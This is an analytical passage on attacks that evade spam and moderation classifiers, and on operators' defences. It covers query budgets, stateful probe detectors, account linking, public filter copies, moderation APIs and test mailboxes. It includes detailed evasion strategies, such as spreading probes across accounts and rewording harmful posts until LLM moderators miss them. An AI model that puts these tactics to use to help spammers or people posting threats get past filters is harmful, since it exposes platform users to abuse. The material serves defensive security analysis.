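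The published volume limits hardly constrain testing. Gmail classes someone as a bulk sender at about 5,000 messages a day. A hundred test messages are 2 percent of that, and even the 4,403 queries that TextFooler needed for long articles would stay below it if sent in one day. If the spammer sends them only to mailboxes the spammer controls, nobody complains. Complaint rules therefore mainly limit how long a successful text remains useful, while strikes on social networks mainly restrict how many texts a spammer can try before finding one.

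### Text attacks with smaller query budgets

While operators tightened their rules, researchers tried to reduce the number of queries an attack needs. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) changed how attacks such as TextFooler rank words. Their program gets its first ranking from a private model trained on other texts, without querying the target. It then estimates how much the target's score would change if each word were replaced by a synonym.

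Testing every synonym of every word would take too many queries, so the program first sorts the altered texts into groups. It converts each text into a list of numbers and checks which side of five random dividing lines the list falls on. Texts that fall on the same side of all five lines are usually similar, so the program submits only one from each group. It then multiplies each word's largest drop in score by the private model's weight for that word, and replaces the words with the highest products first.

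Against BERT, this attack needed an average of 737 queries per long film review and succeeded on 97.4 percent of them. An earlier attack based on particle swarm optimisation had needed 81,351 queries for a success rate of 99.0 percent. The improvement over TextFooler was much smaller, from 1,130 to 750 queries. The figures also depend on which synonyms the attack may use. Under the strictest of four sets of rules, it needed only 379 queries but succeeded on 71.1 percent of reviews.

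The lowest average against BERT was 43 queries, for sentences of about ten words. All these averages cover only successful attacks, so they leave out the queries used in failed ones.

A second method, *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023; a different team from CT-GAT's), saves queries when replacing words. It records how much each synonym lowered the target's score in earlier texts. When the same word appears again, it tests at most about 30 percent of the synonyms, choosing those that lowered the score most. This cut the average number of queries against BERT from 145 to 86 for short film reviews and from 694 to 502 for long ones.

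BufferSearch's record only helps an attacker who has already attacked other texts. On a first post, BufferSearch works much like TextFooler. The experiment used 1,000 short reviews at 86 queries each, or roughly 80,000 queries in total. If nearly all of them were flagged, an attacker on a forum that closes accounts at the seventh strike would lose more than 11,000 accounts.

Both teams also tested fixed query limits, which show what researchers considered a limited number of queries at the time. Maheshwary and colleagues allowed up to 2,500 queries per text. Lv and colleagues tested limits from 30 to 750 queries for short reviews and from 100 to 2,500 for long texts. At seven strikes per account, an attacker would need 358 accounts to send 2,500 flagged queries and five accounts to send 30.

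Neither team counted flagged queries, although Debenedetti and colleagues recommend publishing both numbers so that readers can apply their own costs. Both attacks also need the target's confidence scores, which people who post on a forum don't receive. The share of flagged queries is harder to guess for the hard-label attacks that Guo and colleagues compared, because those attacks edit a passing text back towards the original, and some of the edited versions should pass too.

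### Few queries or none

The number of queries per text is misleading if one attack succeeds far more often than another. Lv and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on the same collection of short reviews. BufferSearch used 86 queries on average and lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.4 to 10.5 percent, a success rate of 88 percent. Texts written to fool a CNN and then submitted to BERT without querying it first lowered its accuracy only to 85.7 percent, a success rate of about 5 percent.

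If nearly all of BufferSearch's queries are flagged, and the average query count includes failed attacks, the attacker has about 97 posts flagged for each success. In the zero-query attack, 95 of 100 posts are flagged and five get through, which is only about 18 flagged posts per success, using the unrounded rate. At seven strikes per account, each success uses up 14 accounts with BufferSearch and three with the zero-query attack.

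More generally, a zero-query attack with success rate *p* produces *(1 − p)/p* flagged posts for each success, which equals 97 when *p* is about 1 percent. The hard-label attacks succeed 78 percent of the time at 100 queries. A zero-query attack breaks even with them, in flagged posts per success, when *p* is about 1.5 percent if half of their queries are flagged, or 0.8 percent if all are. Q-faker's success rates on spam fall on both sides of this range. At 5.1 percent, a spammer would have about 19 posts flagged per success and would be better off without queries. At 0.7 percent, the number rises to about 142, and the spammer would be better off with queries.

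This comparison suits a bulk spammer with many different messages. Someone who wants to publish one particular threat can't replace it with 20 others, and variants of the same text tend to fail together. If the first few fail, testing may be the only way to find a version that passes, even if it uses up 15 accounts. The 5 percent rate also favours the zero-query attacker, because the surrogate and target were trained on the same collection of reviews.

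The zero-query assumption is therefore most realistic where one caught post gets an account banned, or where the sender never learns what happened to a message. It also fits a bulk spammer who could test messages but finds it cheaper to send more of them. It is too restrictive for a persistent attacker on a platform that allows each account several strikes.

An attacker can make about seven to ten flagged posts from one Facebook account before the waiting times become long, and possibly only one or two in groups. The query-efficient attacks against BERT average from 43 to 750 queries, which would require between seven and 108 accounts if nearly every query brought a strike. The pill seller with one account could not run such an attack, but an organised group that already owns hundreds of accounts could.

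## How operators detect and block repeated probing

A strike system counts only the posts that the classifier catches. A spammer who gradually edits a harmless text towards an advertisement may collect few strikes, although anyone who read the posts in order would notice the probing. Stateful detection looks for such patterns in the history of submissions. Operators can also identify related accounts, or tell senders less about what happened to their posts.

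### Comparing each query with earlier ones

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner published an early defence of this kind for image classifiers in 2019. Their detector keeps a separate history for each account. A neural network, trained to give similar pictures similar lists of numbers, converts each image into 256 numbers, and the detector stores these instead of the picture. When a new query *x* arrives, the detector finds the *k* closest queries in the account's history and averages their distances:

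*D(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖*

*E(x)* is the list of numbers for the new query, and *E(x₁)* to *E(xₖ)* are the lists for its *k* nearest neighbours. If *D(x)* falls below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and clears the history, and the operator closes the account.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1 percent of ordinary training images, sent in random order, would cause an alarm. They chose *k* = 50 because a smaller *k* would have required a stricter threshold to keep false alarms at that rate. But with *k* = 50, the detector can't raise an alarm until an account has sent 51 queries.

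This hardly mattered for the image attacks tested. One needed an average of 14,720 queries and caused 288 alarms, and another needed 325,200 and caused 6,377. Both caused about one alarm per 51 queries, the most that the rule allows. At that rate, TextFooler, which averages 228 to 357 queries on short news items, would cause only four to seven alarms. A text attack that succeeded within 50 queries would cause none.

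On a platform that closes accounts at the seventh strike, the detector might never flag TextFooler, because no account would stay open long enough to send 51 queries. The detector would be more useful against attackers whose tests mostly pass. An operator who wants to catch text attacks therefore needs a smaller *k*, or a history that covers more than one account.

The operator must also decide how long to keep the history. Chen and colleagues calculated that storing 100 hours of queries from the busiest possible user of Google's image service would cost at most $0.14 a month. An attacker who waits for old queries to expire would then need about 100 hours to avoid each alarm. The best attack they had adapted to the detector caused 97 alarms, so avoiding them all this way would take more than a year, while a text attack that causes seven would need only 29 days.

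That adapted attack succeeded on 76 percent of images. Another adapted attack, which combined queries with a surrogate model, caused 82 alarms per success but succeeded on only 14 percent of images. Both would have used far fewer accounts than the unadapted attack's 288.

### One history for all accounts

*AdvQDet* (2024) points out that keeping a separate query history for each user fails when an attacker spreads the queries over many fake accounts. Later detectors therefore compare each query with those from all users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) describes how one of them, Blacklight, does this for images. Blacklight rounds the pixel values, slides a small window across the image and, at each position, calculates a hash, which is a short code that stands for the content. It keeps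 50 of these hashes, and two images that share many of them are probably versions of the same picture.

The same idea works with sequences of words. The pill seller's 40-word post contains 38 sequences of three consecutive words. Replacing one word in the middle changes three of them, so the old and new versions still share 35. Even after five widely spaced replacements, they share 23. Two unrelated posts would share hardly any.

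Blacklight's designers also tested a text version on IMDB film reviews. It detected every attack by TextFooler and two similar programs, on average at the second query, and identified more than 99.7 percent of attack queries. It wrongly flagged 0.49 percent of harmless texts. Blacklight rejects suspicious queries instead of closing accounts, so an attacker gains nothing by switching to a new account, and a false alarm blocks only one message from an honest user.

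Repeated probing is easier to detect in long film reviews than in short posts or email. Changing one word in a review of several hundred words leaves nearly all of its three-word sequences intact, but a 14-word post has only 12 such sequences, and one replacement can change a quarter of them. Film reviews by different people also rarely repeat each other, whereas much email does.

### Patterns in a series of queries

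A detector can also examine how a whole series of queries develops. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds a graph by linking each new query to the most similar earlier ones. An attack program typically sends many variants of one version, moves on to a better version, and sends variants of that. This gives the graph a regular, branching shape, while harmless queries form random clusters. The detector discards most of the harmless clusters with a statistical test, then uses a neural network to examine the shape of the rest.

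On four image datasets, the detector's false-positive rate was 0.04 percent. OARS, an attack that adapts to stateful detectors, succeeded against it 4.08 percent of the time, compared with 77.63 percent against Blacklight and 87.72 percent against PIHA, a similar detector. Li and colleagues didn't test text, but TextFooler should produce a similar pattern of queries because it chooses replacements one word at a time.

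Operators can also use the target's scores to detect an attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) proposes a detector that first looks for similar queries and then checks whether their scores are correlated over time. During a word-substitution attack, the scores should gradually fall towards the threshold, while 1,000 copies of a newsletter should all score about the same. The operator can use this check even if posters receive only hard labels, because the operator still has the scores. Against four attacks, all designed for image classifiers, the detector detected up to 100 percent of attack queries, with a false-positive rate of at most 6 percent.

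A malware classifier usually checks whether a program has certain features, just as a simple spam filter checks for certain words, so in this respect malware is closer to text than images are. An attacker also has to change the program without breaking it. Rashid and Such (2023) found in *MalProtect* that detectors based only on similarity or on unusual inputs were much less effective for malware. Their detector combines several indicators, such as the distance between queries and the features they share, and a model learns how much weight to give each. It keeps a single history for all users and reduced the success of query-based attacks on Android and Windows malware classifiers by more than 80 percent. Operators protecting text classifiers should therefore be cautious about relying on similarity alone, even if it works well for images.

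### How many alarms are false

Suppose a service handles 10 million messages a day, of which 5,000 are probes. Its detector catches 90 percent of the probes and has a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. It then raises 4,500 correct alarms and 9,995,000 × 0.001 = 9,995 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

*P · d / (P · d + H · f)*

where *P* is the number of probes, *d* the detection rate, *H* the number of other messages and *f* the false-positive rate. Here it is 31 percent, so an operator who closed an account after every alarm would mostly be closing the accounts of honest users.

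The next table varies only the false-positive rate. The rates come from tests on different data, so the table doesn't rank the detectors.

| False-positive rate | Source of the rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | rate needed for 90% correct alarms | 500 | 90% |
| 0.04% | Li and colleagues, images | 3,998 | 53% |
| 0.1% | Chen and colleagues, images | 9,995 | 31% |
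| 0.49% | Blacklight, film reviews | 48,976 | 8% |
| 6% | 2026 detector, upper limit | 599,700 | 0.7% |

An operator who closes accounts doesn't have to catch every probe. If a detector independently catches each probe with a probability of 10 percent, the chance that an attack with 100 probes causes no alarm is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. The first alarm would come after ten probes on average. The operator can therefore choose a stricter threshold that misses most probes but causes fewer false alarms. This doesn't work for an operator who only rejects individual queries, because the attacker would still get answers to the other 90 percent.

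The problem is harder with real messages than the table suggests, because honest people also send a lot of similar text. Shops send receipts, clubs send newsletters, and people copy the same announcement into several groups. If 500 organisations each send a newsletter to 2,000 subscribers, they produce a million messages, a tenth of the day's traffic, each nearly identical to 1,999 others. A similarity detector could flag almost all of them. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because copies of a newsletter are more alike than the versions of a message in a word-substitution attack.

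The AdvQDet detector had a comparable problem with traffic signs. Ali, Azad and colleagues tested it on pictures of German signs in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. With the looser of two thresholds, it raised false alarms for 91 percent of the signs with a speed limit of 30 and 16 percent of the stop signs. The stricter threshold reduced these rates to 32 and 0.5 percent, but the rate for signs with a speed limit of 80 was still 73 percent.

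Some of these false alarms are avoidable. An attacker learns nothing new from resending an exact copy, so the detector can ignore exact copies. It can also remove names and order numbers before comparing messages, and treat newsletters from established senders differently. A user whose harmless post was rejected by mistake is harder to deal with, because changing a few words and trying again, perhaps several times, looks exactly like probing.

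Operators can send doubtful cases to human reviewers. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Pohl and colleagues, 2011) describes an advertising system that combines automated and semi-automated checks because missing a bad advertisement and raising a false alarm are both expensive. In the example with 10 million messages, reviewing the 14,495 alarms at one minute each would take about 242 hours, which would occupy around 30 reviewers for an eight-hour day for this detector alone.

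An operator also needs to know its false-positive rate. *Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes how Facebook measured its classifiers' performance in 2011. For a small group of users, the system recorded its decisions without acting on them. Facebook could then check, for example, whether people rejected the friend requests that the classifier had labelled as unwanted.

### The trade-off and the claims of perfect defence

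Hooda and colleagues proved that catching more attack queries and raising fewer false alarms are conflicting goals for similarity detectors. In their simplest model, an image consists of *d* numbers. The detector rounds each number to the nearest integer and raises an alarm if two images give the same result. The attacker's queries scatter around one image with a standard deviation of *β*. The detection rate is then limited by

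*detection rate ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))^d · (1 − f)*

*Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a normally distributed value lies below a given point, and *f* is again the false-positive rate. With a single number, *β* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1 percent, the detector can catch at most 68 percent of attack queries. Raising the false-positive rate to 10 percent increases this limit only to 71 percent. With *β* = 0.25, which means the attacker's queries are closer together, the limit at *f* = 0.1 percent is 95 percent.

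For an image made up of thousands of numbers, this formula gives a limit of almost 100 percent, so an operator can't use it to predict how well a real detector will work. The second result covers more general detectors, and its limit is lower when harmless queries are more alike. This fits the newsletter example, although the proof assumes small continuous changes, which aren't possible with words. In experiments with Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million images, a higher detection rate always came with more false alarms.

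Several recent papers nevertheless claim that their detectors stop OARS completely or almost completely. Ali and colleagues tested three of these detectors: AdvQDet, GWAD, which measures how similar the changes between successive queries are, and the detector by Li and colleagues. They used the existing Square Attack and a new attack designed for stateful detectors. The table shows the attacks' success rates and the average share of queries that the detectors caught.

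| Detector | Attack | Success rate | Queries caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWAD | existing, very small changes | 63.8% | 8.7% |
| GWAD | existing, larger changes | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Query Provenance Analysis | existing, standard settings | 32.5% | 98.1% |
| Query Provenance Analysis | existing, adjusted settings | 59.5% | 17.2% |
| AdvQDet | existing, adjusted settings | 14.0% | 99.7% |
| AdvQDet | new, one run | 21.0% | 40.6% |
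| AdvQDet | new, 22 runs, larger changes | 75.5% | 53.0% |

In the third row, the attack still succeeded on a third of the images even though nearly every query was caught. Some of those successes may have had nothing to do with probing. When Ali and colleagues tried Square Attack on AdvQDet with standard settings, it succeeded on 4.5 percent of images, always with the first query, which a stateful detector can't prevent.

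The 75.5 percent in the last row comes from a harder test than AdvQDet's own evaluation, because the attack could alter the images almost twice as much. Under AdvQDet's original limit on alterations, the new attack reached 39 percent after ten runs. Randomly cropping and resizing each image before classification lowered the 75.5 percent to 49 percent. Ali and colleagues also gave the attacker the target's scores, not just hard labels.

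The earlier claims of complete or almost complete protection may be accurate for the attacks tested, but they are little evidence of protection against other attacks. Ali and colleagues recommend that developers report false alarms, use several limits on how much an attack may change an image, repeat attacks after the detector has cleared its history, and design an attack specifically for their own detector. None of the adaptive evaluations described here used text.

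### Linking accounts

An operator who closes accounts needs to know which ones belong to the same attacker, because an attacker with 15 accounts can otherwise lose one and continue with the other 14. Such accounts may share a device, a network address or a payment card, or behave alike, for example by joining the same groups in the same order. Stein and colleagues advise operators to concentrate on whatever is hardest for the attacker to change.

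Phishing messages, which try to trick people into revealing their passwords, were easy for Facebook to filter at first because their subject lines were predictable. When the phishers began to disguise the text with punctuation and images, Facebook turned to network addresses, users' reports and signs of the disguise itself. The phishers could easily reword a message, but to get around the address checks they needed networks of hijacked computers or proxy servers, which pass traffic on under their own addresses.

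Suppose the attacker with 15 accounts uses them one after another, and the operator closes each account at its seventh strike. If the operator doesn't link the accounts, the attacker can collect 105 strikes, enough for the 99 flagged queries in the earlier example. Now suppose that whenever the operator closes an account, it also finds and closes only half of those that remain. The first closure leaves seven accounts, the second three, the third one, and the fourth none, so the attack ends after 28 strikes.

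Linking accounts can also hurt innocent people. If 300 students in a hall of residence share one network address, closing every account at that address because of one spammer would punish 299 others. Operators can treat a shared address as a reason for closer inspection and require more evidence, such as the same device or payment card, before closing an account. The gardening forum can't use payment cards as evidence if membership is free.

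Linking is least reliable when the attacker uses other people's accounts. Malicious software on a victim's computer sends messages from the victim's usual device and address, so neither looks suspicious. According to Stein and colleagues, Facebook found user reports to be the most effective defence in such cases. In *Deep Entity Classification*, Xu, Goossen and colleagues list further difficulties in classifying abusive accounts at Facebook: the features have to resist manipulation, the developers need enough reliably labelled accounts, and the system may have to process billions of accounts.

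Some of Facebook's counters worked without knowing who owned an account. One counted how often a link had been posted in the past hour, and Facebook could update such a counter within 15 milliseconds. A slower calculation, updated daily, counted how many different users had posted the link. If the pill seller spreads 99 posts with the same link evenly across 15 accounts within an hour, no account sends more than seven, but the link counter reaches 99.

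### Hiding, delaying and blurring the outcome

Operators can also make each query less informative. Stein and colleagues divide the contest between attacker and operator into four phases: the attack begins unnoticed, the operator detects it and prepares a response, the response works until the attacker notices, and the attacker looks for a way around it. The operator wants the last two phases to last as long as possible. Facebook therefore let suspected phishing accounts see their own messages while hiding them from everyone else. This fails if the attacker can check for the messages from a second account.

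A ban also gives the attacker information, because the attacker can use its timing to guess which query caused the alarm. Chen and colleagues suggest that the operator could delay the ban until the account's number of queries reaches the next power of two. If no account sends more than about a million queries, a ban can then happen at only 21 points, so it reveals at most log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits, of information about the detector. They estimate that an attacker could otherwise learn about 5.6 bits per account. However, the delay may give the attacker up to twice as many queries before the ban, which is a serious drawback against text attacks that need few queries. If the alarm comes at query 65, the account stays open until query 128, by which time an attack that needs 100 queries has succeeded.

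Delaying the outcome of every post slows an attack, but the attacker can limit the delay by sending queries in batches. Suppose the forum publishes posts once a day, and the pill seller runs the 90-query TextFooler attack from the earlier example. The attack would take 90 days if the seller sent one query a day. But the 40 queries that rank the words don't depend on each other, so the seller can send them all on the first day. The seller can then work on one of the five replacements each day, sending ten queries for each, and finish the attack in six days. Batching requires the seller to send many similar posts at once, which makes them easier to detect.

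A third option is to give an answer that contains little or no new information. According to Ali and colleagues, when AdvQDet detects that a query is similar to an earlier one, it returns the earlier answer. An attacker who changes one word and resubmits the text learns nothing about the effect of the change. But an honest user who fixes a rejected post would get the same rejection again. If the detector mistakes one person's message for another's, the user may receive the answer to the other person's message.

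All these measures make it harder for honest users to understand and challenge a decision. If a post is silently hidden instead of rejected with an error message, its sender may not know there is anything to appeal. In the example with 10 million messages a day, an operator who hid every message that set off an alarm would hide about 10,000 harmless ones daily, and many of the senders would assume that nobody had replied.

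Explanations also reduce spam from people who don't realise they are sending it. Stein and colleagues distinguish fake and hijacked accounts from real users who bother others, for instance by sending friend requests to strangers. Facebook deleted fake accounts and returned hijacked ones to their owners, but taught the real users how to use the site properly. Hiding these users' posts without telling them would not have taught them what they were doing wrong.

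An operator can therefore reserve silent hiding for accounts that are almost certainly malicious and tell everyone else which rule they broke. Naming the rule gives a prober more information than a bare rejection, but much less than revealing the classifier's score or the words that triggered it. Appeals can go to a human reviewer. An attacker could also use appeals to test wording, but if each review takes a day, running 90 tests would be slow, and a person would see every text.

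### Zero-query attacks and bulk campaigns

The similarity detectors cannot recognise the first text of a zero-query attack, because the attacker has sent nothing similar before. The classifier has to catch it, with help from checks on the account and the link. Chen and colleagues therefore combined their detector with a target model trained on altered images. The target's error rate on altered images fell from 73.8 to 14.4 percent for one transfer attack and from 59.1 to 16.4 percent for another. The training also nearly doubled the error rate on unaltered images, from 7.8 to 14.6 percent, so altered images caused hardly more errors than unaltered ones. An email provider could not accept a similar increase in errors on ordinary messages.

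A similarity detector may still stop the second text. SEP-Attack's ten versions of a 40-word post would each change about six words, so any two versions share at least 28 words. If the operator compares posts across all accounts and blocks anything that resembles a rejected post, the attacker gains little from the other nine versions. The success rate would then be closer to that of a single attempt than to the published best-of-ten figures.

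Messages in a bulk campaign resemble each other even if the sender never probes the filter. According to Stein and colleagues, chain letters on Facebook sometimes grew to between 1 and 5 percent of all user communication within minutes. Facebook found them by fuzzy matching, which compares short sequences of characters or words and tolerates small differences. This worked well mainly because people who forward chain letters aren't trying to get past a filter. A spammer who uses a language model to write each message separately leaves fewer matching sequences, but the messages still advertise the same product and usually link to the same shop.

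The sooner an operator recognises a campaign, the fewer messages it delivers. Suppose the pill seller sends 1,000 messages an hour, all of which evade the text classifier. If a link counter triggers a block after 50 messages, the campaign ends in three minutes. Stein and colleagues describe a phishing attack that Facebook detected only in the eighth hour. If detection took that long, the seller would deliver more than 7,000 messages.

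Stein and colleagues consider speed more important than accuracy in such cases. They would rather have a false-positive rate of 2 percent today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, than 1 percent tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. But links to popular news stories also spread quickly, so the operator needs other evidence before blocking a fast-spreading link. Users' reports can provide this, although attackers may file false ones. Facebook therefore limited how many reports a user could make and considered how reliable the user's earlier reports had been.

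A sender who wants to deliver a single threat does not need to repeat anything. If the classifier misses the message, the operator may learn of it only when the recipient reports it.

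## Attackers who can get feedback

Someone who posts a threat once, from a new account, may still have run hundreds of tests first. They could have run them on a copy of the filter, on a public moderation service or through other people's accounts, without the forum's operator noticing. The zero-query assumption describes such senders poorly, because some do query the target and others know far more about it than they could learn from an ordinary surrogate.

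### Private copies of a filter

Anyone can download certain filters and run them on their own computer. An attacker who does this can test as many texts as the computer can process and see the full scores. These tests don't count as queries because the target never receives the texts. If the copy is identical to the target, the attack works as well as one with an unlimited query budget.

A spammer can install SpamAssassin, a public email filter, and see how every change affects a message's spam score. The receiving operator may have changed the threshold, rule scores or blocklists, but the spammer can run unlimited private tests and keep rewording the message to lower its score after the copy accepts it. A message that scores 1.0 on the copy will probably pass even if the operator has lowered the threshold from 5.0 to 4.0 and adds a point for unknown senders. It will still fail if the operator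 adds 5.0 points for a link on its blocklist. Operators who use public software therefore benefit most from the parts that outsiders can't download, such as their own blocklists and rules.

Companies also publish language models made for moderation. Yang, Malloy and colleagues tested two such families, Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026). A platform may use a published model unchanged or train it further on its own posts. If the platform trains it further, the attacker has the right architecture and pretrained model, but not the final parameters.

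How much an attacker loses by testing on the wrong model depends on the models. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss for three commercial language models. The researchers used a program to reword harmful Chinese posts to get them past one model, then gave 1,000 of the final texts to each of the other two. The table shows the percentage of texts each model missed. It counts a reworded text only if another language model judged that readers would still recognise the harmful meaning.

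| Model that judges the texts | Original texts | Reworded for another model | Reworded for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7 | 48.7 to 52.8 | 73.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2 | 50.3 to 52.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 52.9 to 55.4 | 73.0 |

Testing on another model improved the attacker's results roughly 40% to 50% as much as testing on the target did. The comparison is approximate because the middle column comes from samples, while the other two come from all 5,002 texts.

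An operator can exploit this loss by running two different moderators and publishing only what both accept. In the sample of texts reworded for GPT-5.5, 76.6 percent got past GPT-5.5 and 50.3 percent got past Claude Sonnet 4.6, so at most 50.3 percent could have got past both. The second moderator adds its own false alarms, which Jian and colleagues didn't measure.

### The published part of Gmail's malware detection

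Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied a case outside text, Gmail's attachment checks, in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. Gmail first scans a file for signs of known malware, then identifies the file's type and sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type. One of the programs that identify file types is Magika, a neural network that Google has published, so attackers can have an exact copy. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the PDF may go to a scanner that isn't designed to find malware in PDFs.

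Magika's code and parameters were public, and Gmail was using the same parameters at the time. The attackers could therefore calculate exactly how to fool Magika, which directs files to specialised scanners, without knowing anything about those scanners. Neither the scanners nor Magika's training data was public.

Nasr and colleagues at first only suspected that Gmail used the published version. They confirmed it by sending several files through Gmail and comparing the results with those from their copy. Their attack made a few queries by the definition used here, and they then did the rest of the work in private. An attacker who assumed that the versions matched would have made no queries.

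Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, however large the file is. Nasr and colleagues tested seven common file types and changed only bytes that don't affect how the file works. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika at least 90 percent of the time for every type. That rate is for Magika alone, and they describe only one demonstration against the whole of Gmail's detection, in which a malicious PDF arrived in a second account they controlled. They had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus programs didn't recognise, and they also had to get it past Gmail's simpler file-type checks. This shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would have worked.

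Nasr and colleagues then looked for ways to make the public copy less useful:

| Change to the private model | Effect |
|---|---|
| Retrain it from different random starting values | Success with ten changed bytes falls from 90 to 35 percent, but rises again if the attacker trains several surrogates |
| Read different parts of the file | Transfer falls, but the attacker can narrow down the parts by sending test files |
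| Train it on altered files | Accuracy on ordinary files falls from 99 to 97 percent when the training allows for ten changed bytes, and below 90 percent for 15 |
| Scramble the input with a secret key | Even an attacker with 512 surrogates succeeds only 20 percent of the time with 50 changed bytes |

Google has deployed the last of these in Gmail. Before the network reads a file, the program divides the selected bytes into blocks of 16 and applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each block. The private model is trained on the scrambled bytes. An attacker without the key can't produce the same input, so surrogates trained with other keys predict the private model's behavior poorly. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

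The same method probably wouldn't suit a spam filter. Scrambling blocks of letters would destroy the words and word fragments that a model such as BERT has learned to interpret. Nasr and colleagues suspect their defence works because file types differ so clearly, and they don't know whether it would work for harder tasks. The defence also doesn't stop an attacker who can send many queries to the live system. But operators of text filters can still avoid deploying the exact model that they or someone else has published.

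### Public moderation services

A moderation API is an online service that classifies texts for other companies' programs. A developer sends a text and receives a decision or a score for each category of harmful content. An attacker can register as a developer to get the scores that forums and social networks hide from the people who post.

OpenAI's *Is the Moderation endpoint free to use?* says that the company's moderation service is free for API users and doesn't count towards their monthly usage limits. In May 2026, OpenAI separately limited free-tier users to 250 requests a minute, 5,000 requests a day and 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a minute. These limits rise automatically as a customer uses and spends more.

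These limits barely hinder an attack on a short text. TextFooler needed 228 to 357 queries on average for news items of 43 words. If a token is about three quarters of a word, the token limit allows about 175 such texts a minute, so an attack would take one to two minutes. The daily limit would allow 14 to 21 of these attacks. An attack on an 885-word article would take almost nine hours, because it would need 4,403 queries of about 1,200 tokens each.

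Flagged texts also attract less attention on a moderation API than on a forum, because customers use the service to check texts that may be harmful. The provider could still look for long series of nearly identical texts. But a customer that forwards its users' posts may also send many similar texts, and the provider may not know how the customer uses the answers.

OpenAI's models are built to detect harmful content, so the service would help someone trying to disguise a threat more than someone advertising slimming pills.

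### Why a platform may decide differently

A platform may not publish a text that passes a moderation API, even if the platform uses the same API. OpenAI advises developers to use the results to enforce their own policies, for example by filtering a text, sending it to a reviewer or acting against the account. Each developer decides which result leads to which action.

Suppose the API gives a threatening message a score of 0.42. A platform that hides texts scoring 0.5 or more would publish it, while one with a threshold of 0.3 would hide it. A third might send everything above 0.2 to a human reviewer. Yang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for two services that return continuous scores, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Google's Perspective API, because neither prescribed a specific one. An attacker doesn't know which threshold a platform uses either, but can again allow for this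 by rewording the text until it scores far below any plausible threshold.

An attacker who gets a low score from the API learns only how one model scores the text in isolation. The platform may add its own model, check the link and the account, or consider the conversation in which the text appears. It may also use a different version of the API's model, because OpenAI lets developers keep a specific version when a newer one is released.

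The platform can't detect tests that the attacker runs on an API or penalise anyone for them. It can make those tests less useful by training a model on its own removed posts and using the API as one of several sources of evidence.

### Test mailboxes

A spammer can test a message by opening a mailbox with the intended recipients' provider, sending the message there and checking whether it lands in the inbox or the spam folder. Companies that send newsletters have a legitimate reason to do the same. Nasr and colleagues used this method when they sent the malicious PDF to their own second account.

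Each message sent to a test mailbox yields a hard label from the real target, which is more relevant than an answer from an offline copy. These tests also cause no complaints. But the result may not apply to other recipients. Providers judge senders as well as texts, so a message that gets through to five test mailboxes may be filtered when the spammer sends 50,000 copies and people report them. A provider that adapts its filter to each user may also treat mail from a familiar sender more leniently than the same mail from a stranger.

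The provider can look for mailboxes that receive a series of similar messages from one sender and little other mail. It can also reconsider a message after delivery. If enough of the first 1,000 recipients report a campaign, the provider can move the remaining copies to the spam folder, even though the text passed all of the spammer's tests. The spammer therefore learns from those tests only how the filter initially treats a message.

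### Pooled accounts

Several people, or one person with several accounts, can pool their test results. Every result comes from the real target, so the pooled results are as relevant as those from a single account, and having more accounts allows more queries before they run out.

Pooling accounts can also reduce how many are lost to strikes. In the earlier example, an attacker needed 99 flagged queries and used up 15 accounts at seven strikes each. If a group sends one of these queries from each of 99 accounts, each account gets one strike, for which Facebook usually gives only a warning. The group still has 99 working accounts at the end. Whether this is cheaper than using up 15 depends on what accounts cost and whether the group needs them for other purposes.

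Combining the results is hard because the same text can score differently from different accounts. On the gardening forum, the original advertisement scored 6.7 from a new account and 3.7 from a trusted one. If one member's version is hidden and another's is published, the group may wrongly conclude that a small change in wording made the difference. Similar accounts, such as unused ones created on the same day, are best for these tests, but they are also easier for the operator to link.

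A strike system that looks at one account at a time would miss such a group, but a detector that compares posts across accounts could recognise the 99 similar versions.

### Learning from a campaign's results

A spammer can also send two versions of a message to different recipients and compare the clicks or sales, as advertisers do. As described earlier, 10,000 recipients are enough to distinguish a message that reached everyone from one that the filter blocked completely.

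Smaller differences are much harder to detect. Suppose that one version reaches 50 percent of inboxes and another 60 percent, and that one in 1,000 people who get the message in their inbox clicks on the link. If the spammer sends 10,000 copies of each, they can expect five clicks from the first and six from the second. Chance could easily produce that difference. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, the spammer would have to send about 860,000 copies of each version.

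Campaign results are therefore useful to an attacker who tries a few very different messages and keeps the one that works, but not for attacks such as TextFooler, which combine many small improvements and need a score to recognise each one. The filter may also change between campaigns. If each round takes two days and the operator retrains every night, the spammer's results always come from an outdated filter, although anything learned about evidence that hasn't changed, such as a blocked link, remains valid.

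Operators can weaken some of the signals. A mail program that loads every image when a message arrives, whether or not anyone opens it, makes invisible tracking images useless. But no operator can hide the sales from a spammer, so a bulk spammer always receives some feedback.

### Coded language

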